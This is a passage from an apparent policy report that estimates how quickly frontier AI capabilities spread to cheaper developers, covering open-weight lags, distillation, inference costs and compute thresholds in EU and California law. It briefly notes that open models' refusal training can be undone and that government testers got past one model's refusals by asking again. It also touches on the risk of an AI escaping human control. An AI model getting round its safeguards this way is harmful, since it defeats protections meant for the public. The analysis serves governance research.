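*Constant rates.* Progress is unlikely to be as smooth as the formula implies, because a few big changes produced most of the past gains that Gundlach and colleagues estimated. If such gains depend on ever larger runs, a slowdown in spending would slow algorithmic progress as well. An analyst can allow for changing rates by multiplying the yearly gains together until the product reaches 165. If algorithms improve tenfold in the first year and threefold a year after that, the example run costs $11 million after one year and $1 million after 2.6 years.

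Newcomers may not get the same efficiency gains as the leading developers, who employ many of the best researchers and share less than they used to. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and methods in 2019 but revealed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. If a newcomer needs *k* times as much compute as the best developers for the same result, the wait grows by ln(k) ÷ ln(h × a). A tenfold handicap adds 1.5 years at the threefold rate. Such handicaps are realistic, since Mertens and colleagues estimated differences of up to 61-fold between developers. This correction suits a typical newcomer but not the most efficient followers, because the fast catch-up estimates already describe them.

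*Enough data and skill.* Staff costs do not fall by a factor of 4.5 every year. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts junior researchers' pay at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. At DeepSeek's rates, five people would use half to all of a $1 million budget in a year. If half the budget is left for computing, the wait is 3.9 years. If nothing is left, the budget is too small however cheap chips become. The formula is therefore more reliable for budgets of $10 million than for budgets of $100,000, unless the staff are unpaid. Data can also be an obstacle, particularly in specialised fields where one company holds most of it, although better algorithms often reduce the data needed as well as the compute.

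The final training run is only part of the computing cost of developing a model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared three companies' total spending on research computing with their estimated spending on the final runs of released models. The final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of the total at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 percent at its competitor MiniMax. Dividing $165 million by the highest and lowest of these shares gives a total of $730 million to $1.7 billion, and a wait of 4.4 to 5.0 years at the threefold rate.

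That is probably too long for an imitator. The totals include basic research and work on other models, and a company that follows the leaders can skip experiments whose results it already knows. MiniMax's higher share fits this explanation but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to draw a conclusion from.

They also assume that the two Chinese companies' chips achieve 15 to 35 percent of their peak speed in pretraining and rent for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At 15 percent and $3.00 an hour, the example run costs about $560 million instead of $165 million, which adds ten months to the wait. A newcomer with poor software or slow connections between its chips could easily be in that position.

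### When the critical period starts and ends

The critical period is the time between a leader first reaching a capability and actors with a given budget being able to reach it too. Its length depends on which actors a government is worried about. At the threefold rate, the critical period after the example run lasts four months if the concern is a few large companies or states with $100 million each, and 3.4 years if it is groups with $1 million.

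Governments cannot use all of that time. Pilz and colleagues note that developers may not notice everything a new model can do, and some dangerous abilities may be discovered only after its release. If testing takes six months to reveal a capability, governments have 2.9 years to prepare instead of 3.4. If the developer publishes the model's parameters, governments may have no time left when the danger is discovered.

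The critical period may also be longer for later capabilities. If the cost of frontier training keeps growing at the rate Epoch AI finds, a capability that first appears next year may require a run that costs 3.5 times as much as this year's. A group with $1 million would then have to wait about ten months longer after that capability appears than it would for this year's frontier capability. The barrier around any one model still falls over time, but each new frontier model starts with a higher barrier as long as leaders keep increasing their spending and new capabilities keep needing larger runs.

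### The case that leaders stay ahead

The performance effect alone keeps a richer developer ahead, and growing budgets widen the gap. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, which includes the effects of both cheaper chips and larger budgets. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, a leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, compared with 4.47-fold for a developer on a fixed budget. By the time a $1 million run can match today's example run, a leader that started with that run would have about 10,000 times its initial effective compute.

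In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI asks whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference by using it more efficiently. They could invent better methods, but large developers can run more experiments, and OpenAI and Google produced many of the biggest advances of the past decade. They could also copy the leaders. For example, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. But leaders can copy too, and they keep improving while a follower carries out its training run. Distillation helps followers more than leaders and might make them several times as efficient. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that these approaches together probably can't make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

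Mertens and colleagues' data support the same conclusion. In their sample, the training compute of the best-scoring models rose almost 5,000-fold in about two years, and that increase alone can account for the entire rise in the top score.

A fivefold yearly increase may not last, though. If it did, a single frontier run would cost more than $10 billion by the second half of 2029. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the computing cost of current runs at about $500 million and expects $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. It warns that companies may cut back sharply if such investments don't bring in enough revenue.

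The length of training runs also limits growth in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that frontier runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, which produced about a third of that growth. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. Frontier runs may reach that length around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer and the number of chips didn't grow faster to compensate, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. A developer on a fixed budget gets only 1.49-fold growth, so the leaders' advantage in compute would still widen, but more slowly.

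### The argument that cheap and expensive models converge

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, accept that the gap in compute will keep growing but argue that it will matter less and less. Their "meek" models are those that developers train on a small fixed budget. The argument rests on the scaling law for a language model's loss:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

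C is effective training compute, and 1.7 is the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove, because nobody can predict human text perfectly. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 percent of the rest, so each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before.

In their calculation, two developers start with $1,000 each, enough for 10^20 FLOP. Hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, for both developers. One also increases its spending by *s* = 3.57-fold each year. The difference between their losses after *t* years is:

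gap = 1070 × [((h × a)^t × C₀)^(−0.155) − ((h × a × s)^t × C₀)^(−0.155)]

C₀ is the compute they start with. Both terms in the brackets shrink towards zero, and the leader's shrinks faster. The gap therefore grows at first, while the leader is improving quickly, and then closes as the leader runs out of loss to remove. It is largest at:

peak time = ln[ln(h × a × s) ÷ ln(h × a)] ÷ (0.155 × ln s)

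With these values, the peak comes after 3.3 years. The following figures apply the paper's equations to later dates:

| Years | Leader's spending on one run | Meek model's removable loss | Leader's removable loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $67,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.012 |

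After ten years, the leader spends 340,000 times as much as its competitor, yet the gap is less than half its peak. The spending in the last row roughly equals the world's annual economic output, so no leader could follow this path for 20 years. If the leader's spending stopped growing, the gap would close even sooner.

The timing is less certain than the direction. Using an older estimate of the exponent, 0.057 instead of 0.155, moves the peak from 3.3 years to about nine. The timing also depends on the starting budget, because the years are counted from when that budget was enough for a frontier model. The paper puts that date at 2017 for $1,000. For models with 7 billion parameters, which it dates to 2023, the predicted peak is around 2027.

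The calculation also makes strong assumptions. It assumes that both developers get the same gains in hardware and algorithms, and that both train their models on the same fixed body of human text. Developers now also train models by trial and error and on text written by other models, which can teach skills that are rare or absent in human writing. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson say they are unsure whether their result holds for such training.

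Above all, the calculation requires that a small difference in loss mean a small difference in usefulness. The paper supports this with an ideal observer who reads text to work out which of two models predicts it better. The smaller the gap in loss, the more tokens the observer needs. With a 5 percent chance of error, the paper's formula gives about 13 tokens at the peak, 30 after ten years and 220 after 20. Even 220 tokens is less than a page, so such an observer could still easily tell the models apart.

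The paper's evidence from real models is mixed. The best models available at a fixed price per token have moved closer to the best models overall. But for models of a fixed size, a rough stand-in for fixed training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing.

### Why the choice of measure decides the result

Several of the same researchers later narrowed the claim. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that cheap and expensive models converge on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score capped at 100 percent. A developer whose compute keeps growing eventually gets close to the limit, even if a richer competitor got there much earlier. Without an upper limit, models generally converge only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. If the measure rises in proportion to the logarithm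 of compute, the leader's advantage grows by the same amount every year.

The same ability can often be measured either by accuracy on single steps or by the length of task a model can complete. Suppose one model makes a mistake on 1 percent of the steps in a task and another on 0.01 percent. They score 99 and 99.99 percent on a test of single steps, and the difference looks trivial. On a long task in which every step must be right, the first model has an even chance of completing about 70 steps and the second about 7,000. A software company that checks its AI's work every few minutes might be happy with either model, but one that wants to leave the AI alone for a week needs the second.

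In chess, the value of more computing power depends on the opponent. Computers and chess programs have improved so much that a cheap phone can beat the world champion, so more computing power is useless to anyone who only wants to beat humans. But in a match between two chess programs, the one with more computing power still has an advantage.

Fogelson and colleagues also illustrate how far a developer on a fixed budget falls behind in time. At recent growth rates, the developer needs 1.8 years to increase its effective compute by as much as a leader does in one. Its lag therefore grows every year, even when the difference in test scores is shrinking. Both sides of the dispute can find supporting data, depending on whether they measure the lag in years or the difference in scores.

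The theorems are about the long run and don't give dates. If leaders keep some improvements secret, or gain more from new methods because their training runs are larger, convergence takes longer but still happens, as long as followers' effective compute keeps growing exponentially.

### Absolute and relative capability

A regulator can use the duration formula directly when the danger depends on absolute capability, meaning that most of the harm becomes possible once a model passes a fixed level. Fogelson and colleagues give examples such as guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon and reliably helping someone reproduce a known software vulnerability. In these cases, overseeing a few leading developers works only until others can afford the same capability, and the table gives a rough estimate of when that will happen.

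Some dangers depend on how capable an actor's model is relative to its opponents' models. Pilz and colleagues give the example of financial trading, where a tiny advantage in speed can bring most of the profit. In such cases, oversight of the current leaders can keep working if the definition of a leader is updated as the frontier advances. The concern is then that the few developers at the frontier may gain too much power.

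Many risks combine the two. In computer security, finding a particular flaw requires a fixed level of skill, but breaking into a network whose defenders are using AI to fix flaws is a contest. Leaders' models could protect everyone else if defenders got them early and acted on what they found. Defense may be harder in biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker model. In that case, the leaders' advantage gives little protection, and the fixed level of capability needed to design the toxin still matters.

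The risk that an AI system escapes human control divides in the same way. If one uncontrolled system at today's frontier level would be enough to cause a catastrophe, every additional developer who can build such a system adds to the danger. But if many well-behaved systems could contain a few uncontrolled ones, having many developers at that level might make the world safer. Fogelson and colleagues leave open which view is right.

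Export controls on chips can keep a rival behind on a relative capability for as long as they work, but they only delay it from reaching an absolute capability, and the formula gives the length of that delay. If controls double what a rival with $1 million pays for computing, it matches the example run less than six months later at the threefold rate. If they also stop it from benefiting from further hardware improvements, the wait rises from 3.4 years to 5.3.

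## Checking how capabilities spread without a large training run

The duration formula applies to developers who train a model from scratch. A group with $1 million would rarely do that. It could download a published model, train a small model on a stronger model's answers, or pay a few dollars to use a model it could not afford to build. It could also get more out of a weaker model by having it reason for longer. Thieves who copied a closed model's weights would avoid the training cost.

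### How far open models trail closed ones

When a developer publishes an open-weight model, others can use it without paying to train it. How soon they get a new capability this way depends on how far the best open models lag behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI measures this lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Between January and May 2026, the best open models were on average four months, or eight points on the index, behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models, which include most of the leading open ones, have trailed American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

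The four-month figure is imprecise. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has gained about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and at that pace eight points take about seven months. The two figures differ partly because scores jump whenever a strong new model comes out, so the lag in months depends on the timing of a few releases. A range of four to seven months is safer for planning.

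Some of these open models took little compute to train. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $10 million at the March 2026 rental rate. It scored slightly higher than Grok 4, which came out six months earlier and took about 86 times as much compute. That ratio overstates the usual reduction in compute, because Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size and the two scores are too close to show which model is better. Still, the estimate puts Kimi K2.5 below the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

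### Kimi K3

The strongest test of the lag so far came in the summer of 2026. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”* (许, 2026) reports that K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion for each token. Moonshot also released a 47-page technical report and some of its software. It withheld the training data, the complete training system and the reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Outsiders can therefore run K3 and train it further, but they can't repeat the original training.

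K3's size gives a rough limit on its training compute. Pretraining takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so K3 would have reached 10^25 FLOP after 16 trillion tokens and 10^26 after 160 trillion. Alibaba used 18 trillion for Qwen2.5, a Chinese open model from 2024. K3 therefore probably used more compute than the EU's threshold and less than the example run, unless reinforcement learning added a very large amount.

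How far K3 trails the American frontier depends on the measure. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) that K3 came third on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 calculates that this score put K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the frontier. On a preliminary ECI score, K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

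The two indexes weight skills differently. Artificial Analysis gives 58 percent of the weight to agentic tasks and short coding problems, which are among K3's strengths. The ECI instead estimates how hard each benchmark is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. It also includes difficult mathematics, where K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older.

Moonshot has since updated K3. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the new version, whose weights Moonshot released in November, is the same size and had more reinforcement learning for coding, financial research and long agent tasks. Huawei has adapted its own AI systems to run the model, so people who can't buy American chips can still use it. The July lag may not apply to K3.1 Pro, because the American companies had also released new models by November.

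### What an index of benchmarks can miss

A regulator who looks only at a model's average score can miss the skills that matter most to them. According to scaling01, Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks, none of which tested cyberattack, biology or chemistry skills. K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35, which is useful evidence about coding and image tasks but little evidence about whether K3 could help someone build a weapon.

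*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), directly measures the cyber skills of two open Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a longer test, the models had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older.

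AISI concludes that open models trail by four to seven months in cyber skills, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. It gives less weight to the long tests because it has fewer of them. The simulated networks also have no active defenders, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, likewise found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for cyber work when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. By October 2026, the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index was GLM-5.3, which was six to seven months behind according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

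A higher benchmark score doesn't always mean a more useful model. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) ran their own set of benchmarks for SemiAnalysis and found that K3 scored higher than Fable 5. They still prefer Fable 5 for daily work, partly because of the software around it and partly because public benchmarks are easy to imitate in training.

The same analysis divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. With each new era, the time open models took to match its first leading closed model fell by about half. They took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which opened the agent era. Three eras are too few to establish a trend, and the result depends on which models and tests represent each era. For example, open models took six months to match GPT-5.2,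 another early model of the agent era.

Indexes also compare only publicly released models, but leading developers may use a stronger model internally, or offer it to a few customers, long before they release it to the public. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026. Based on the overall trend, Scaling01 estimates that Chinese developers would need 11 months from that release to match it, about twice K3's measured lag. This projection relies on an estimated score for Mythos Preview and assumes that past trends continue.

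### Why open release is hard to reverse and may not continue

Once a developer publishes the weights, it can't recall the copies or see how people use them. It can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often undo that training. AISI's testers met few refusals and got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's by asking again. K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot, but someone using the model secretly can ignore that requirement.

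The measured lag also depends on whether leading developers keep publishing. Epoch AI describes companies moving in both directions. Meta's chief executive argued for open models in 2024, but the company later moved towards closed ones. Baidu, a Chinese company that had favoured closed models, opened one after the success of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from January 2025. DeepSeek now sets safety conditions for publishing its most capable weights, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). Brand and Lambert report in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (2026) that, in October 2026, the American and Chinese governments were both moving towards some control of open models.

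A single developer can give everyone its model's level of capability by publishing the weights. If no capable developer did so, outsiders would have to pay the full cost of training a comparable model, though learning from closed models might reduce that cost.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. This takes less compute than learning the same skill alone because the teacher has already found good solutions. A model that learns mathematics by reinforcement learning may write thousands of tokens for an attempt and learn only that the final answer was wrong, while a student trained on a correct worked solution can learn from every step. In the original form of the technique, the student also learns from the probability the teacher assigned to each possible next word. Outsiders who use a closed model usually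 see only its text, which gives a student less information but can still be enough.

DeepSeek showed this with R1, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. It trained several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs. Epoch AI gives the results on a school mathematics competition (AIME), a broader set of competition problems (MATH) and hard science questions (GPQA Diamond):

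| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model distilled from R1 kept most of R1's score on MATH but lost most of R1's ability on science questions, where guessing would score 25 percent. Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimates that reaching the same scores without distillation would take several times the pretraining compute for the science questions and hundreds of times or more for MATH. A dangerous skill that consists mainly of a procedure might therefore transfer to a small model more easily than one that needs wide knowledge.

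About 4 billion tokens of output are enough to distil R1. By the six-operations rule, training the 32-billion-parameter student on them once takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, or around $1,300 of rented H100 time at the March 2026 rate. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) gives a price of $0.60 per million output tokens for a newer open DeepSeek model, so 4 billion tokens from that model would cost $2,400. Both sums are small because Alibaba had already paid to pretrain the student and DeepSeek to train the teacher.

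Distillation helps much less when a company wants to match frontier models across all capabilities. Ho's evidence on general ability is thin. Olmo 3, an American open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini, which Ho treats as a distilled model, only about 56 percent of the time, but OpenAI's mini models tend to be worse at tasks that require recalling many facts.

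Ho gives four reasons why distillation's several-fold saving would not close a tenfold gap in compute. Small student models lose ability, as the table shows, and developers may tune them to particular benchmarks. Leading developers can keep their best models private or sell them only to chosen customers. A student model that must act reliably in many situations also needs its own reinforcement learning, because it can't learn everything from another model's successes.

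In the duration formula, a threefold saving shortens the wait by about nine months if algorithms otherwise improve threefold a year. If an analyst uses one of the faster catch-up rates, subtracting those months could count the saving twice, because the models used to estimate those rates may already have learned from stronger ones.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

In early 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models. Ho reports that MiniMax may have collected up to 100 billion tokens, 25 times the amount needed to distil R1. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who follows open models, thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model's later training.

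Anthropic competes with the companies it accused of copying, and its accusation does not establish how much the copying helped them. scaling01 looked for indirect evidence and found that leading Chinese developers had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since autumn 2025, despite having less compute. Distillation could explain this, but so could the general advantage of following developers who have already shown what works, or deliberate training for the skills the index measures. The comparison also focused on the two fastest-improving Chinese developers, which makes the pace look more unusual than it was.

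The dispute matters for forecasting because a follower that depends on distillation needs continued access to leading models. If leading developers could block that access, the lag would grow. But they would have to distinguish competitors collecting training data from the many businesses that legitimately buy large amounts of output, and they could not stop followers from distilling open models such as K3.

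### What it costs to run a model

K3's parameters take up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. Five ordinary servers with eight H100s each can hold them with some memory to spare. Those 40 chips are 1/800 of the number the example run needs, and they would rent for about $2,300 a day at the March 2026 rate. Compressing each parameter to half a byte would roughly halve the number of chips but might reduce the model's quality somewhat.

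Serving a large public takes far more computing power than running a model for a small group. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers within days of announcing K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights let other companies run the model on their own chips. A shortage of chips can therefore limit how many people one company serves without preventing a small group from running the model for itself.

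The price of using a given level of capability is falling quickly. *The Price of Progress* calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest price any provider charged. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a fixed score on science and mathematics tests fell five- to tenfold a year. Costs fell faster for high scores, at 31-fold a year for the highest group on GPQA Diamond and 1.7-fold for the lowest. Some of the decline came from competition between providers, so technical improvement alone would have lowered costs more slowly.

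Prices per token can be misleading because reasoning models use many more tokens per answer. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that between April 2023 and March 2025 the price of a token fell more than tenfold at equal performance. A user whose new model writes ten times as many tokens per answer would save nothing from a tenfold fall.

Although last year's level of capability gets cheaper every year, the cost of running the newest and best models on these benchmarks has risen three- to 18-fold a year, as they have grown larger and reasoned for longer. *The Price of Progress* found open models at most of the low and middle prices on GPQA Diamond, while closed models had the lowest error rates.

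In AISI's cyber tests, open models were also cheaper than closed models of similar ability. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 on tasks that both could solve every time. These figures are based on advertised prices, which a provider can set below its own costs.

### How soon a home computer can match the frontier

Many models now run without a data centre. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best open models small enough to run on one gaming chip matched the frontier models of six to 12 months earlier. According to the Longterm Wiki, which keeps a copy of the analysis, the chip was Nvidia's RTX 5090, priced under $2,500. The comparison used four general measures, including GPQA Diamond and people's ratings of chatbot answers.

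Epoch AI warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer because developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks. The R1 results suggest it might also be longer because small models lose broad knowledge before they lose mathematical technique. The estimate also predates the growth of long agent tasks, in which small errors accumulate.

Developers still publish models of this size. In early December 2026, Alibaba released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B, whose name indicates 35 billion parameters with 3 billion active for each token. At half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 17.5 gigabytes, which fits in the 32 gigabytes of memory on an RTX 5090. Even if the true lag is two years instead of one, a rule that tracks purchases of data-centre chips would miss people who run such models at home.

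### How longer reasoning raises capability

A model's training compute is fixed once training ends, but the model can still perform better by using more computing power on each answer. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it replies. Each step takes more computation, and the model can build on what it has already written, check it and try another approach. Developers teach models to do this well with some extra training through reinforcement learning. After that, users can get better answers by paying for more tokens.

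Another way is to make many attempts and keep the best. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and a 95 percent chance in 300. Repeated attempts help only if the user can recognise a correct answer. A program can quickly test whether an exploit works or whether a mathematical proof is valid. Checking a new chemical or biological design may take weeks in a laboratory, so hundreds of mostly wrong suggestions are much less useful.

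More inference cannot replace every missing ability. In AISI's simulated attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step, then stalled with much of its token budget left. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked a particular hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. *The Price of Progress* found that about half of the improvement on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher spending on inference. The share was much smaller for competition mathematics and software engineering, possibly because reinforcement learning had improved those skills without making each answer more expensive.

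Reinforcement learning uses a lot of inference. 许 reports that Moonshot created 51 million isolated computing environments to train and test K3. In each one, the model could install software, edit files and run tests on a temporary computer. Some environments were idle up to 98 percent of the time between the model's instructions, so Moonshot built a system that pauses them and can restart them in as little as 49 milliseconds. A newcomer that starts from an open model skips pretraining but needs much of this infrastructure to improve the model in the same way.

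### Whether inference weakens thresholds or favours owners of chips

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that the effects of extra inference depend on how developers use it. If they use most of it to answer users, open or stolen weights would matter less, because whoever has them must still pay heavily for each use. Rules based on training compute would also become much less effective. If developers use the inference during training, the effects are harder to predict. A model could reason at length, and the developer could then train its successor to reach the same answers directly, perhaps repeating the process many times.

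In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) argues against relying on training totals alone. He or she suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that reasons longer or makes repeated attempts. The hundredfold saving is an illustration, not an experimental result. Even a tenfold saving would bring the training total down to 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold. Ansari still regards training thresholds as a useful first filter, and finds that commercial providers already have much of the technology they would need to monitor inference. That monitoring would not cover people who run models on their own machines.

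The more times someone needs to use a capability, the more of their advantage chip owners regain. Running K3 takes about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. A single very long task of 100 million tokens takes about 2 × 10^19 operations, or one five-millionth of the example run, which a small group can easily afford. A million such tasks would take about a fifth of the example run, which only a large company or a state could pay for regularly.

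Having more chips is therefore a large advantage wherever the number of running copies matters. A developer with a million H100s could run 25,000 copies of a model as large as K3, each on 40 chips, and assign them to research or to searching for software flaws, while a group with 40 chips could run only one. If a danger depends on relative capability, the richest actors may stay well ahead even after open weights spread.

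It protects much less against a harm that needs only one success. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It turned them into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Anyone with a modest budget could pay that, and the attacker didn't need a frontier model.

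A reader's comment on MIRI's catch-up analysis similarly argues that models do today's tasks so cheaply that, if those tasks were catastrophic, the cost of inference would hardly matter. The same reader expects this to change with harder tasks, which may need enough inference for its cost to matter. OpenAI once spent about $3,000 per task to get a high score from its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual reasoning puzzles. That price would deter casual use, but if it fell five- to tenfold a year, as *The Price of Progress* found for other benchmarks, it would reach $10 in two and a half to three and a half years.

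## Choosing which developers a rule covers and when to revise it

A compute threshold places duties on anyone who trains a model with more than a set number of operations. It can require the developer to test the model before release, but it doesn't cover people who download an open-weight model or pay to use a closed one. To choose the number, a legislature has to decide whether to cover whichever developers are at the frontier or every developer whose model has a certain dangerous ability.

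### Why one number cannot serve both purposes

A rule aimed at the frontier needs a compute threshold that rises as the largest training runs grow, while a rule aimed at a fixed capability needs one that falls as better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach that capability. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that international agreements would likewise have to lower their limits over time to keep covering the same dangers.

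Suppose a legislature sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP today and wants it to track both frontier training compute and the compute needed for a fixed capability. The table shows where the threshold would have to move if frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, and if the compute needed for a fixed capability falls threefold or tenfold a year.

| Years from now | To follow the frontier | To follow a fixed capability (3-fold fall) | To follow a fixed capability (10-fold fall) |
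|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10^24 |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10^28 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 10^23 |

After three years, the two purposes need thresholds more than 3,000 times apart, even at the slower rate. A threshold left at 10^26 FLOP would serve neither purpose. With chips improving 1.49-fold a year, a run of that size would cost about $50 million, so the rule would burden many companies far behind the leaders. A developer could also match a model trained today with 10^26 FLOP by using only 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a run that would cost less than $2 million and fall below the threshold.

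Lawmakers have mostly aimed their rules at developers on the frontier. California's legislators wrote in the findings of their 2025 law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), that they wanted to track the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They conceded that those companies' models might also pose catastrophic risks one day, and that addressing those risks might require another law. But the harms the law is meant to prevent don't change as the frontier advances. They include expert-level help with a biological weapon that contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, and a model able to give that help is no less dangerous after the leading developers have built more advanced ones.

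The EU's AI Act is less clear about whether thresholds should rise or fall. Article 51 (in the copy on ai-act-law.eu) requires the European Commission to amend them when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", citing algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold that tracks a capability. Cheaper hardware makes large runs common, which is a reason to raise a threshold that tracks the frontier. The Commission wrote in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that the threshold should continue to single out the most advanced models, which suggests an increase. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically. The Act has no formula for adjusting the threshold automatically.

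### The EU's presumption

The EU has the lowest threshold for advanced models and the most ways to correct it. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model counts as a systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators assess with benchmarks and other technical tools, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

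A company can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because it has very many users or access to powerful tools, but someone has to notice the model first.

The Commission also uses a second, much lower threshold to help decide which models count as general-purpose. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that the Commission proposed 10^22 FLOP in its working paper and raised this to 10^23 in the final guidelines, for models that can generate language or turn text into images or video. Developers of these models have lighter duties.

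The Act's recitals count all computing meant to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than about a third of the original training compute. For a model at the 10^25 threshold, that is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Very useful modifications can take far less. For instance, training a 32-billion-parameter student model on DeepSeek-R1's outputs takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP.

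### The American rules

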